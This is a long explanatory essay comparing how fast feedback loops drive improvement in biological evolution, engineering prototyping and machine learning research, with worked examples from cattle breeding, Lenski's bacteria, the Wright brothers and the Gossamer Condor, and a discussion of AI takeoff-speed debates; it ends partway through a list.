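# Feedback loop speed in evolution, engineering and machine learning research

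## What is a feedback loop, and why might its speed matter for AI?

A feedback loop is a process in which the result of one step alters the next. Evolution, engineering and machine learning research all follow a similar loop. Each round produces variants of a design, tests them, and starts the next round from the better ones. One round of human evolution, a generation, takes two or three decades, while a small experiment on a language model can finish in five minutes. People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether short rounds make AI progress easier or harder to control.

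### Trial and selection

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the best-known description of the loop. *Creativity*, part of Psych Web's online psychology text, quotes the three essentials he listed in 1969: variations must occur, a consistent criterion must select among them, and some mechanism must preserve and propagate the selected variations. A year later the biologist Richard Lewontin drew a similar list from Darwin's theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* gives his three requirements: individuals must vary, the variants must differ in fitness, and offspring must inherit those differences.

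Preservation is easy to overlook, and Campbell gave it more weight in his later writings. A process that doesn't preserve its successes starts every round from the same place. Variation and preservation also work against each other. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, illustrate this with a crystal growing in solution. If the solution is too hot, atoms that land in the right position shake loose again, and at absolute zero nothing moves, so no new order can form. They use examples so far from biology because they regard variation and selection as a general way of explaining why one thing fits another. On that view, the pattern can apply to engineering even if nothing in engineering resembles a gene.

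Finches are the textbook example of a feedback loop in evolution. On an island where the seeds have hard shells, birds that hatch with stubby beaks get more food and leave more young. Over generations, stubby beaks become dominant in the population without anyone choosing the variants or running the test.

In engineering, a person does both. The British inventor James Dyson built 5,127 prototypes of his first cyclonic vacuum cleaner over five years, an average of nearly three a day, according to *The engineering story*, his company's own history. He changed one aspect at a time, according to the design museum Cooper Hewitt. This method is laborious, but it shows which change made the difference.

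In machine learning, a model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is one complete computation that fits those numbers to data. Developers of language models begin with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better, and pretraining loss is the loss on text the model has not seen before. Later stages, called post-training, shape the model's skills and behaviour, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. All of these stages use computing power, or compute, which a company has to divide among training the final model, running that model for customers, and testing research ideas. The share used for testing ideas is called experiment compute.

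A machine learning researcher changes the training code, runs it and checks the loss. In *autoresearch*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) gave this work to an AI agent, a language model that can write and run code on its own. The agent edits a single file, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, and keeps the edit if the loss has fallen. Karpathy expected about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the design's success to its test, which checks whether a single number went down.

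Post-training results can take more interpreting. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which agents do post-training research, and includes a record of one agent twelve hours into its work. A program monitoring the training log woke the agent when a new result appeared. The agent compared the model's answers before training with its answers at step 25. It also checked how much the last 6,000 characters of the answers would compress, to find any that repeated endlessly. Then it rewrote part of the training code and continued with the new version.

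### What "fast feedback" can mean

The phrase "feedback loop speed" conflates four quantities. The first is cycle time, the time from trying a design to being able to build on the result. In evolution, this is the generation time, the average age of parents at reproduction. The second is gain per cycle, the average proportional improvement from one round of trial and selection. The third is the number of trials run in parallel. These trials cannot build on one another's results as serial trials do. The fourth is the quality of the test, or how closely a good score tracks what matters.

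Plant and animal breeders have a formula that keeps these apart. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* gives the breeder's equation as

genetic gain per year = (h² × i × σ) / t

Here t is the length of a breeding cycle in years, and σ is the spread of the trait in the population. Heritability, h², is roughly the share of the visible variation that parents pass on, and i is how far the chosen parents are above the average. Breeders can raise i by testing more candidates and h² by running more careful trials. Parallel trials and a better test therefore both increase the gain per cycle, which is the numerator, while cycle time is the only term in the denominator.

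Dairy farming shows what happens when t falls. Breeders used to wait until a bull had milk-producing daughters before they could judge him. Since about 2009 they have been able to estimate his value from his DNA. In the United States this raised the annual gain in net merit, an index of a cow's lifetime profit, from $40 to $85. Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, attribute the increase mainly to a halving of the generation interval, but note that shorter generations help as long as accuracy does not suffer too much. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, found that the generation interval of French Holsteins also halved after the same change, but annual gain rose by only 33%, so each generation brought about a third less improvement than before.

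A feedback loop can also work well and still do harm if it tests for the wrong thing. Between 1964 and 2004, American breeders selected Holsteins for milk, and annual yield per cow rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that the time cows needed to conceive increased by about 30 days over the same period. The University of Minnesota kept an unselected herd under the same conditions as a selected one, and the unselected herd showed neither trend, so selection probably caused both. A shorter generation time would presumably have brought the extra milk and the lost fertility sooner.

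The value of parallel trials depends on whether the results are shared. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to improve the training code for a small language model. The agents did not control the program that scored their trials. One agent working alone completed 2.26 trials an hour, and ten specialist agents completed 18.15 between them. At those rates, 200 trials took the lone agent about 88 hours and the ten about 11. Over those trials, the lone agent reduced the loss by 0.52% and the ten by 0.73%. The ten read a shared record of earlier trials before proposing new ones, so their work was partly serial. In a version without that record, 200 trials reduced the loss by only 0.33%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be luck.

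### Cycle time and growth

A short calculation ties cycle time to the pace of progress. Suppose each cycle multiplies performance by 1 + s, where s is the gain per cycle, and lasts T years. In t years there is room for t/T cycles, so performance grows by a factor of (1 + s) raised to the power t/T. Taking the natural logarithm and dividing by t gives the logarithmic growth rate:

g = ln(1 + s) / T

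The doubling time, the time performance takes to double, is ln 2 divided by g.

A workshop that improves its product by 10% once a year has a growth rate of ln(1.10), or 0.095 a year, and a doubling time of a little over seven years. A competitor gains only 1% per cycle but completes a cycle every week. Its growth rate is 52 × ln(1.01), or 0.52 a year, so its product improves by 68% in a year and doubles in 16 months. Even with a weekly gain of 0.2%, the competitor would still improve faster than the workshop.

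The formula is true by definition for any average gain and cycle time, so it cannot be used to predict what happens when someone shortens the cycle. Halving T doubles g only if s stays the same, as it roughly did for American Holsteins but not for French ones. The gain s can also change when T is constant. Ning and colleagues ran their ten agents to 900 trials. The first 200 trials reduced the loss by 0.73%, and all 900 reduced it by 0.81%, so the average later trial achieved about a thirtieth as much as the average early one.

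### Continuous is not the same as slow

Writers on AI use the word takeoff for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

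Much of the later argument is instead about whether progress is continuous, meaning that slightly lower levels of capability precede each new level, with no large break from the earlier trend. Continuous progress can be fast or slow. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress is continuous and AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

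The usual test for a "slow" takeoff comes from *Takeoff speeds* (2018), in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, so even the four-year doubling would be much faster than any recent growth.

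A post on the forum LessWrong, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, shows how much speed the test allows. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human labour and AI output triples every year. The calculation below keeps human output fixed at 1.

| Years from parity with human output | AI output | World output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1% |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
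| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

World output first doubles within one year between year 0 and year 1. Over the previous four years it grows by a factor of 1.98, and any ordinary growth in human output raises that above 2. This takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though annual growth climbs from 2% to 100% in four years. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, along an equally smooth curve, the takeoff counts as fast. The first one-year doubling then starts when AI output is an eighth of human output, so AI has added only about an eighth to the world economy in the preceding four years. The test thus depends on speed as well as smoothness, and a takeoff can fail it without any discontinuity.

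The label has irritated both Christiano's allies and his opponents. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because readers will predictably take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is far off. Another complication is that Christiano's test measures economic output. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how quickly AI's capabilities improve from how quickly its impact on the world grows. Regulation or slow adoption could keep a steep rise in capability from showing up in output figures for some time.

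### Two rival claims

One view is that fast feedback makes AI progress gradual and steerable, because short cycles let developers take small steps and test each one. If a slightly less capable system always precedes a dangerous one, developers can find faults in the weaker system first, and governments have some warning.

The rival view is that fast feedback lets capability compound faster than observers can follow. The growth rate is the gain per cycle divided by the cycle time, so small gains add up quickly when cycles are short. Observer lag, the time from a change in a system to an effective response by the people and institutions overseeing it, need not shrink when the cycle does. AI that takes over research might shorten the cycle further.

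Both claims are consistent with small steps. They differ on how many steps happen before anyone can respond, and on whether a small step on the developers' test is also a small step in what the system can do. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the second question at length.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden AI takeoff, draws on evolution, the only process known to have produced human intelligence, which it did by trial and selection. He emphasises that brains grew for hundreds of millions of years with modest effects on the planet, but that the human line then went from its common ancestor with chimpanzees to building spacecraft in some seven million years. Christiano prefers to compare AI to ordinary technology, because companies design, fund and test it for usefulness, and because ships, computers and chess programs mostly improved along steady curves. Yudkowsky can cite inventions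 too, including the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this exchange of analogies "reference class tennis" and observes that, with enough things to compare AI to, people can reach any conclusion they want. Cycle times and gains per cycle are harder to choose selectively, because they can be measured for cattle, vacuum cleaners and training runs alike.

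## How much does evolution gain from each generation?

A helpful mutation improves a population only as fast as it spreads. Geneticists measure its advantage with the selection coefficient, s. If carriers of a mutation leave 101 offspring for every 100 left by non-carriers, s is 0.01. The gain per cycle, which is the improvement in the whole population's average, is much smaller than s.

### How long a useful mutation takes to spread

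Let p be the share of gene copies in the population that carry the mutation. From one generation to the next, p grows at a rate of roughly

dp/dt = s × p × (1 − p)

The geneticists Motoo Kimura and James Crow argued in *Natural selection and gene substitution* that this equation holds reasonably well whether a population is growing, shrinking or stable. The spread is slow at first because few carriers exist to reproduce, and slow again at the end because few non-carriers are left to displace.

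Humans and most animals have two copies of each gene, so a population of N individuals has 2N copies, and a new mutation starts at a frequency of 1/(2N). Solving the equation from that point until only one copy lacks the mutation gives

time to spread ≈ (2/s) × ln(2N) generations

With s = 0.01 and N = 10,000, this comes to 200 × 9.9, or about 2,000 generations. Laboratory *E. coli* go through about 6.6 generations a day, so they need around 300 days. Bacteria have one copy of each gene, so N replaces 2N in the formula, which shortens the time by about three weeks. Humans, at about 28 years a generation, need about 55,000 years.

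Population size makes little difference to this time. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, which uses N in place of 2N, calculates that a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000 and 875 through one of 500,000. But doubling the advantage halves the time.

Most useful mutations disappear before they can spread through the population. While a mutation is rare, its few carriers may die young or leave no offspring by bad luck. A LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Seq Rerun: Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyways)*, gives the chance that a single new mutation will spread in a large population as about 2s, where s is the mutation's fitness advantage. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore disappears about 49 times out of 50. Larger populations produce more mutations each generation, so the same mutation arises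 more often and has more chances to spread.

Once the mutation has spread, average fitness is 1% higher than before. Over 2,000 generations, that is an average gain of 0.0005% per generation, with a peak of 0.0025% when the mutation is halfway through its spread. Many mutations can spread at the same time, so the total gain per generation could be much higher, though biologists have argued since the 1950s about how much higher.

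### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed that deaths limit how fast evolution can proceed. For one version of a gene to replace another, individuals without the new version have to die, or fail to reproduce, more often than those with it. Haldane called these extra deaths "selective" and called their total over the whole replacement the "cost of selection".

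*Substitution load revisited* sets out the calculation for an organism with one copy of each gene. In a population of N, there are s(1 − p)N selective deaths in each generation. Adding these up while p rises from its starting value, p₀, to nearly 1 gives

total selective deaths ≈ −N × ln(p₀)

The total number of selective deaths does not depend on the selection coefficient, because a stronger advantage causes more deaths per generation but the replacement takes fewer generations. If the mutation starts at a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the total is about nine times the population size.

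Replacing a gene takes more deaths in organisms with two copies of each gene, and Haldane settled on 30N as a typical figure. He also assumed that only about 10% of deaths depend on an individual's genes. *The cost of natural selection revisited* (Nunney, 2003) explains that a stable population can lose only N individuals per generation, so 0.1N deaths per generation are selective. Haldane's limit was therefore one gene replacement every 300 generations (30N / 0.1N), or every 8,400 years for humans. At that rate, about seven mutations with a 1% advantage could be spreading at any one time.

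The 10% figure is an assumption, and the limit is directly proportional to it. If half of all deaths were selective, a replacement would take 60 generations. The subtitle of *Substitution load revisited* states that "a high proportion of deaths can be selective".

Critics also objected that Haldane ignored competition. In many species most of the young die anyway, for lack of food or space. If the less fit die in place of others, selection adds no deaths to the total. Biologists call this soft selection, and Nunney accepts that it reduces or removes the cost of selection. But he doubts that it applies when the environment keeps changing in one direction, because a badly adapted animal won't necessarily flourish even with few competitors.

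The biologist Joseph Felsenstein attributed the cost to environmental change. He wrote in his abstract that a favourable mutation that spreads in a constant environment "does not impose any cost". In his analysis, too high a cost in a deteriorating environment leads to extinction rather than slower evolution.

Nunney tested Haldane's limit with computer simulations. The environment changed steadily, and a population survived only if it kept replacing old versions of one to seven genes with new ones. He shortened the time allowed for each replacement until populations began to die out. The number of new beneficial mutations per generation mattered most. With more than one every two generations, populations kept up with changes much faster than Haldane's limit would allow. Below that rate, the minimum time needed for each replacement rose steeply. At a mutation rate of five in a million, a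 population needs about 50,000 members to produce one beneficial mutation every two generations. Haldane's figure of 300 generations per replacement therefore looks like one of many possible values, and large populations can evolve much faster.

### Bits per generation

Other researchers have measured the gain in bits of information, where one bit is the amount needed to choose between two equally likely options. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay used this measure to compare populations with and without sex. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies. MacKay found that a population relying on mutation alone gains at most about one bit per generation, while one that also recombines parents' genes gains on the order of √G bits.

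The gain per generation depends on how much fitness varies. Among random genomes of G bits, the number of good bits has a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the less fit half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. Sex then shuffles the survivors' genes and restores much of the variation, so the next generation can gain a similar amount. Without sex, good mutations that arise in different lineages compete and cannot combine.

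*The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (2009) describes a similar contrast in other models. The speed of evolution rises in proportion to population size with sex, but only with its logarithm without sex. Parallel trials add little if one lineage can't benefit from another's mutations, much as Ning and colleagues' AI agents made less progress without a shared record.

For a genome of 100 million bits, √G is 10,000. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, regards such a rate as absurd and attributes it to the assumption that the effects of genes add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes. If one fails, improving the others doesn't help, so fitness is closer to a product than a sum. Worden also objects that only an observer who already knew which bits were good could measure MacKay's information.

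Worden had proposed a stricter limit in 1995, based on visible traits. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and selection leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit. By his calculation, a species with n offspring per pair can gain at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation over the long run, or one bit with four offspring and two with eight. MacKay replied that the result came from treating each individual's chance of having young as fixed by its genes, when individuals compete. Worden considers this objection irrelevant but admits that his own proof is not rigorous.

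Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, went some way towards settling the matter. They proved a general upper bound, which for sexual species is

information gained per generation ≤ 2 × N × C

where C measures how unequal the individuals' expected numbers of offspring are. The bound is higher than the early limits by a factor on the order of the population size, but populations can approach it only if selection on each gene is weak. When selection on a single gene is very strong, the old limits are about right. Worden's enzymes are a good example of genes that matter a great deal individually. Many other traits depend on large numbers of genes with tiny effects, and for these MacKay's sum is a more reasonable approximation.

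With a population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably undid earlier adaptation.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest direct measurement of gains per generation comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. He started twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks of glucose solution. Every day, someone moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold. This takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings, so the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations a day.

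The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive the cells later. Six of the populations descend from a strain that forms red colonies on a particular test plate, and six from a nearly identical strain that forms white ones. Researchers can therefore mix evolved bacteria with an ancestor of the other colour, let them compete, and count the colonies of each colour to see which has grown faster. *LTEE Updates* (Barrick, 2025) reported that the team froze the samples from generation 82,500 in November 2025. Each year of daily transfers adds about 2,400 generations.

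The early gains were large. *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, Lenski's own review, describes fitness rising in steps during the first 2,000 generations, as mutations with big effects took over. One improvement was that growth started sooner. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), the ancestor took about an hour to begin growing in a fresh flask, while its descendants begin almost at once.

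Progress then slowed, and biologists generally expected it to stop because the environment never changed. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Wiser et al., 2013) compares two curves with 50,000 generations of data. One levels off at a maximum. The other is a power law, in which the logarithm of fitness rises with the logarithm of time, without a maximum. Both curves fitted well, but the power law fitted much better. When fitted to the early data alone, it also predicted later fitness accurately.

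Under a power law, the gain per generation eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of generations that have passed, so generation 50,000 brings about a tenth as much improvement as generation 5,000 did. *A Long Way Left Up Darwin’s Mountain* (Zimmer, 2013) reports the team's estimate that the bacteria, which then took 55 minutes to divide, would take 23 minutes after another million years, or 2.5 billion generations. Each tenfold increase in the number of generations would make them divide only about 20% faster.

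Wiser and colleagues reproduced the power law with a model that included two effects. Useful mutations help less in bacteria that are already fit, and lineages with different useful mutations compete, which slows the spread of each. Such competition also limits MacKay's sexless populations.

### The citrate eaters

One population evolved the ability to eat citrate, which the fitness curve gave no reason to expect. The flasks contain citrate, a chemical that helps the bacteria take up iron, but *E. coli* normally can't eat it when oxygen is present. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, the liquid in one flask turned cloudier than usual because some of the bacteria had begun to feed on the citrate, which was far more plentiful than the glucose. Michigan State University reports that they used it poorly at first because their metabolism was adapted to glucose.

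The long wait had two possible explanations. The ability might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, or an ordinary mutation in a cell that earlier mutations had prepared. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by thawing bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples were significantly more likely to produce them. At least one preparatory mutation had therefore appeared by about generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before citrate eaters were first observed.

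The delay also depended on the conditions. *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli* (Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich, 2016) reports that selecting directly for growth on citrate produced citrate eaters in as few as 12 to 100 generations. In Lenski's flasks, the bacteria spent much of each day growing on glucose, so a cell with a slight ability to use citrate may have gained little from it. The replays still show that, under Lenski's conditions, a population's history affected what it could evolve next. Two populations with similar fitness could differ in how close they were to a major new ability, and the competitions against the ancestor would not have revealed this difference.

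### Why the measuring interval matters

An event like the citrate change looks sudden over a few weeks but barely shows in an average over 30,000 generations. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich found in the 1980s that evolution generally appears slower when researchers measure it over longer intervals.

Palaeontologists often express rates in darwins, where one darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.72, in a million years. If a bone becomes 10% longer in a century, the rate is 953 darwins. If another species' bone becomes 10% longer in a million years, the rate is 0.095 darwins. According to *Fluctuating selection*, real measurements show a similar pattern. For intervals of up to ten million generations, the rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the interval, so the total change hardly depends on that length.

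Reversals may explain why measured rates of evolution are lower over longer intervals. A beak may grow deeper in dry years and shallower in wet ones, so a measurement over a long interval captures only the small net change. If a trait changed steadily in one direction, its measured rate would be the same over any interval. If it wandered at random, the rate would be inversely proportional to the square root of the interval's length. A rate inversely proportional to the length itself suggests that the trait fluctuates around a nearly fixed value.

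O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, offer measurement error as another explanation for the high rates found over short intervals. The error is about as large for a short interval as for a long one, so dividing it by a short time produces a high rate even if nothing has evolved. When they shuffled the amounts of change at random among the intervals, shorter intervals still tended to show higher rates. *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* raises a similar concern about plotting a rate against the time used to calculate it, and addresses it by comparing island and mainland species over equal intervals.

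That precaution makes sense under either explanation, because a rate measured over a decade will nearly always look like a burst beside one measured over a million years. To judge whether a change was sudden, researchers need to define "sudden" and compare the change with others over the same length of time. Two human fossils 55,000 years apart are close together by the standards of the fossil record, but the gap between them is 2,000 generations, long enough for a mutation with a 1% advantage to spread gradually through the whole population.

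Gingerich applied his method to the human brain in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, which combines 233 skull measurements covering 3.2 million years and calculates a rate of change between every possible pair. It then uses the relationship between rate and time interval to estimate the change in a single generation, which no one could measure directly from fossils.

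### Generations since the split from chimpanzees

If the human and chimpanzee lines separated about seven million years ago, and a generation lasted 28 years throughout, the human line has gone through 250,000 generations. Earlier ancestors may well have bred younger, and at 20 years a generation the number would be 350,000. Lenski's bacteria would need 103 years to complete 250,000 generations, and have completed about a third of them so far.

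The proposed limits give very different ceilings for what selection could have achieved in that time.

| Basis of the limit | Most that selection could add per generation | Total over 250,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane, with 10% of deaths selective | 1/300 of a gene replacement | About 830 gene replacements |
| Worden, with four offspring per pair | 1 bit | 250,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes |
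| Hledík and colleagues, with N = 10,000 and C = 0.03 | 600 bits | 150 million bits, or 19 megabytes |
| MacKay, with a genome of 100 million bits | About 10,000 bits | 25 times what the genome could hold |

Worden concludes from his limit that the human brain contains very little new design information compared with what it inherited from earlier mammals. That conclusion doesn't follow if the higher limits are right. None of these figures is an estimate of how much information selection actually added, which can't be determined from the number of generations alone.

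All of the limits describe a process without foresight. Selection preserves a mutation only for its effects on the organisms that carry it at the time. In the citrate flask, the preparatory mutation's usefulness 10,000 generations later could not have helped it spread. It must have had some other benefit, been carried along with a beneficial mutation, or spread by chance. A designer who knew the goal could have kept it on purpose and looked for the mutation that was still needed.

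Evolution also has no way to direct a solution from one lineage to others that need it, although sex combines useful genes within a species and bacteria sometimes pick up genes from unrelated bacteria. The other eleven flasks contain the same citrate, but because the experimenters keep the populations apart, each one would have to evolve the ability to eat it from scratch. An engineer with one working prototype and eleven failing ones could copy the working design.

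## Do shorter prototype cycles make engineering progress faster?

Engineers can shorten a cycle in ways that evolution can't. They can test one part of a design without building the rest, and use the results to predict how an untried design will behave. The Wright brothers' wind tunnel tests of 1901 and the human-powered Gossamer Condor aircraft of 1976 and 1977 show both methods. Broader evidence comes from comparisons of how quickly dozens of technologies have improved.

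### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a full-size glider in 1900 and another in 1901. The 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated from the tables of the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. According to *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*, a third glider would have been guesswork, and at one glider a year the brothers might have needed several lifetimes to find a workable design.

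The Wright brothers first tried a quicker test on a bicycle. They attached a model wing and a flat plate to a wheel on the handlebars, then rode through the streets of Dayton, Ohio, to create a wind. Lilienthal's tables predicted the angle at which the wing's lift would balance the drag on the plate. NASA's *1901 bicycle tests* reports that the lift was much lower than predicted, but that the brothers found the conditions hard to control.

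The Wright brothers built a wind tunnel to test model wings, which they cut, hammered and soldered from steel strips 1/32 of an inch thick. One balance measured lift and another measured the ratio of lift to drag. According to NASA, one brother read the angle from a dial through a window in the top of the tunnel. They changed only one feature between models, as Dyson later did with his vacuum cleaners.

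Accounts differ on the number of models. NASA gives a range of 100 to 200, from which the brothers chose about 30 for detailed tests. The National Park Service gives more than 200 in about two months, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission counts 38 in the formal tests, which ran from late November to mid-December. Two hundred models in two months is more than three a day, or 1,200 times the rate at which the brothers had been building gliders.

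A tunnel test measured only lift and drag, while a glider flight also tested the controls, the strength of the frame and the pilot's skill, so the Wright brothers' progress did not become 1,200 times faster. But some of the tunnel results applied to every wing they might build. Lilienthal's tables turned out to be largely correct, and much of the error came from Smeaton's coefficient, an older figure for the pressure of moving air. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the brothers gave their 1902 glider a wing they had never tested in the tunnel. They could use measurements of many wings to design a new one, which natural selection cannot do because it can only choose among existing variants.

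### The Gossamer Condor

In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered a prize for a human-powered flight in a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart. The aircraft had to clear a 10-foot barrier at the start and finish. Nobody managed it for 18 years, although the prize rose to £50,000.

Earlier aircraft flew mainly in straight lines, and their distances grew slowly. Human Powered Flight's *The Gossamers* compares the 712 metres flown by the Mufli, built in 1935, with the 2,094 metres flown by the Japanese Stork some forty years later. Distance therefore grew by 2.7% a year, doubling about every 26 years. Many designers tried to reduce drag with smooth, rigid wings. Lambie's *Gossamer Condor* (1978) cites the British Puffin II as an example of the weight added by closely spaced ribs and a stiff covering.

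The American aerodynamicist Paul MacCready instead made his aircraft very large, light and slow. For an aircraft of a given shape,

power needed ∝ weight^(3/2) / wingspan

so doubling the span without adding weight halves the power. His Gossamer Condor had a 96-foot wing made of aluminium tubes, piano wire and thin plastic film, and it weighed about 70 pounds. At such a low speed, the drag of the bracing wires was tolerable.

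The wire-braced frame was also easy to mend. If a tube buckled, the team cut out the damaged section and riveted in a sleeve. James Burke, a member of the team, recalled "hundreds of flights and many crashes" in a case study reprinted in SoarTech (1987). On one attempt at the prize, the wake of a crop-dusting plane snapped the main spar and tore the covering. Lambie thought the team could repair the damage in a few hours. For one larger change, the team rebuilt, re-covered and refitted an entire wing in two weeks.

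| Date | Length of flight | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 1976 | 40 seconds | Parker MacCready, hang-glider pilot |
| January 1977 | 2½ minutes | Greg Miller, champion cyclist |
| March 1977 | 5 minutes | Greg Miller |
| 23 August 1977 | 7½ minutes, completing the course | Bryan Allen |

Flight time grew elevenfold in eight months, doubling every ten weeks. Some of that gain came from a change of pilot, and a crude first aircraft leaves much room for improvement. Still, the Condor had soon flown for more time than all other human-powered aircraft combined, according to Human Powered Flight.

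Even after all this flying, the team did not know how to turn the aircraft. They tried spoilers, rudders and a conventional tail, and each time the aircraft slid sideways towards the ground. The Condor and its pilot weighed about 220 pounds, but banking the huge wing also meant moving some 600 pounds of air. *Aerodynamics of Flight at Speeds Under 5m/s* (Lissaman, Jex and MacCready, 1979) describes how calculations and underwater tests of a small model helped the team understand the problem. They narrowed the wingtips, which reduced the amount of air the wing had to move.

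The final step was to add a lever that twisted the wings, giving the inner wing a steeper angle to the air during a turn. Several people had suggested something similar earlier, but MacCready had assumed, without calculating, that such gentle turns wouldn't need it. Once he did the calculation and the team fitted the lever, pilots could make smooth turns immediately. He could have done the calculation sooner, without any more test flights.

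Some of the Condor's fastest design cycles were on a computer. An experienced user could develop half a dozen wing cross-sections in an hour, each correcting a fault in the last. Lissaman and colleagues reject the idea that the team worked by random "cut and try", but the team sometimes simply kept what worked. When a thicker wing performed worse than the old one and nobody found out why, they put the old one back.

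Moncourtois reports in *Gossamer Condor* that AeroVironment, the company MacCready founded, credits him with the advice "Find a faster way to fail, recover, and try again". Burke attributes the aircraft's success to slow flight as well as quick repairs, and both came from the same wire-braced structure. The case therefore can't show how a rival with a heavier design would have done with equally quick repairs.

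A single change, a new propeller, let Allen fly MacCready's next aircraft, the Gossamer Albatross, for much longer. In April 1979 he flew it for 18 minutes with the old propeller, and then for 69 minutes with one that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had designed from aerodynamic theory. Two months later he crossed the English Channel with the new propeller.

### The experience curve

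Manufacturers have a longer record of improvement through repetition. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright, no relation to the brothers, published a study of how the cost of building aircraft fell as factories produced more of them. Later researchers found similar patterns in many industries. On an experience curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

c(y) = c(1) × y^(−α)

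Here y is the number of units made so far, c(y) is the cost of the latest one, and α sets the rate of improvement. Each doubling of y multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 0.8 as a typical value for this factor, so α is about 0.32. The cost then falls by 20% per doubling, a percentage called the learning rate.

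Suppose a factory's 100th machine costs $1,000. At a 20% learning rate, the 200th costs $800, the 400th $640 and the 800th $512. After ten doublings, the 102,400th costs about $107.

How long each 20% saving takes depends on the rate of production. A factory that makes 100 machines every year needs one year to raise its total output from 100 to 200, two more to reach 400, and another four to reach 800. Each doubling, and the 20% saving that comes with it, therefore takes twice as long as the one before. Improvement in Lenski's bacteria slowed in a similar way.

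Suppose a competitor starts at the same time and takes half as long to make each machine. At any date it has made twice as many, so its latest machine is 20% cheaper. The gap stays at 20%, so both factories' costs fall by the same percentage each year. On an experience curve with steady production, halving the cycle time therefore gives a one-off advantage but no lasting increase in the rate of improvement. In the growth formula g = ln(1 + s) / T, the competitor has a shorter T, but its s is smaller because it has already used up the easier savings.

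Costs fall by a steady percentage per year only if output keeps growing. If cumulative output doubles every two years, a 20% learning rate reduces cost by about 11% a year.

The curve doesn't prove that experience causes the savings. Lower prices also attract buyers, so output may grow because costs have fallen. Cumulative output is also only a stand-in for the number of attempts at improvement, which is harder to count. McNerney and colleagues note that researchers also use investment, research spending or time as stand-ins, and disagree about which is best.

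### Connections between components

McNerney and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why costs follow such a curve and why some technologies improve faster than others. In the model, a product consists of components, and changing one of them also changes the cost of others that depend on it. Each attempt at improvement has three steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for that component and all those it affects.
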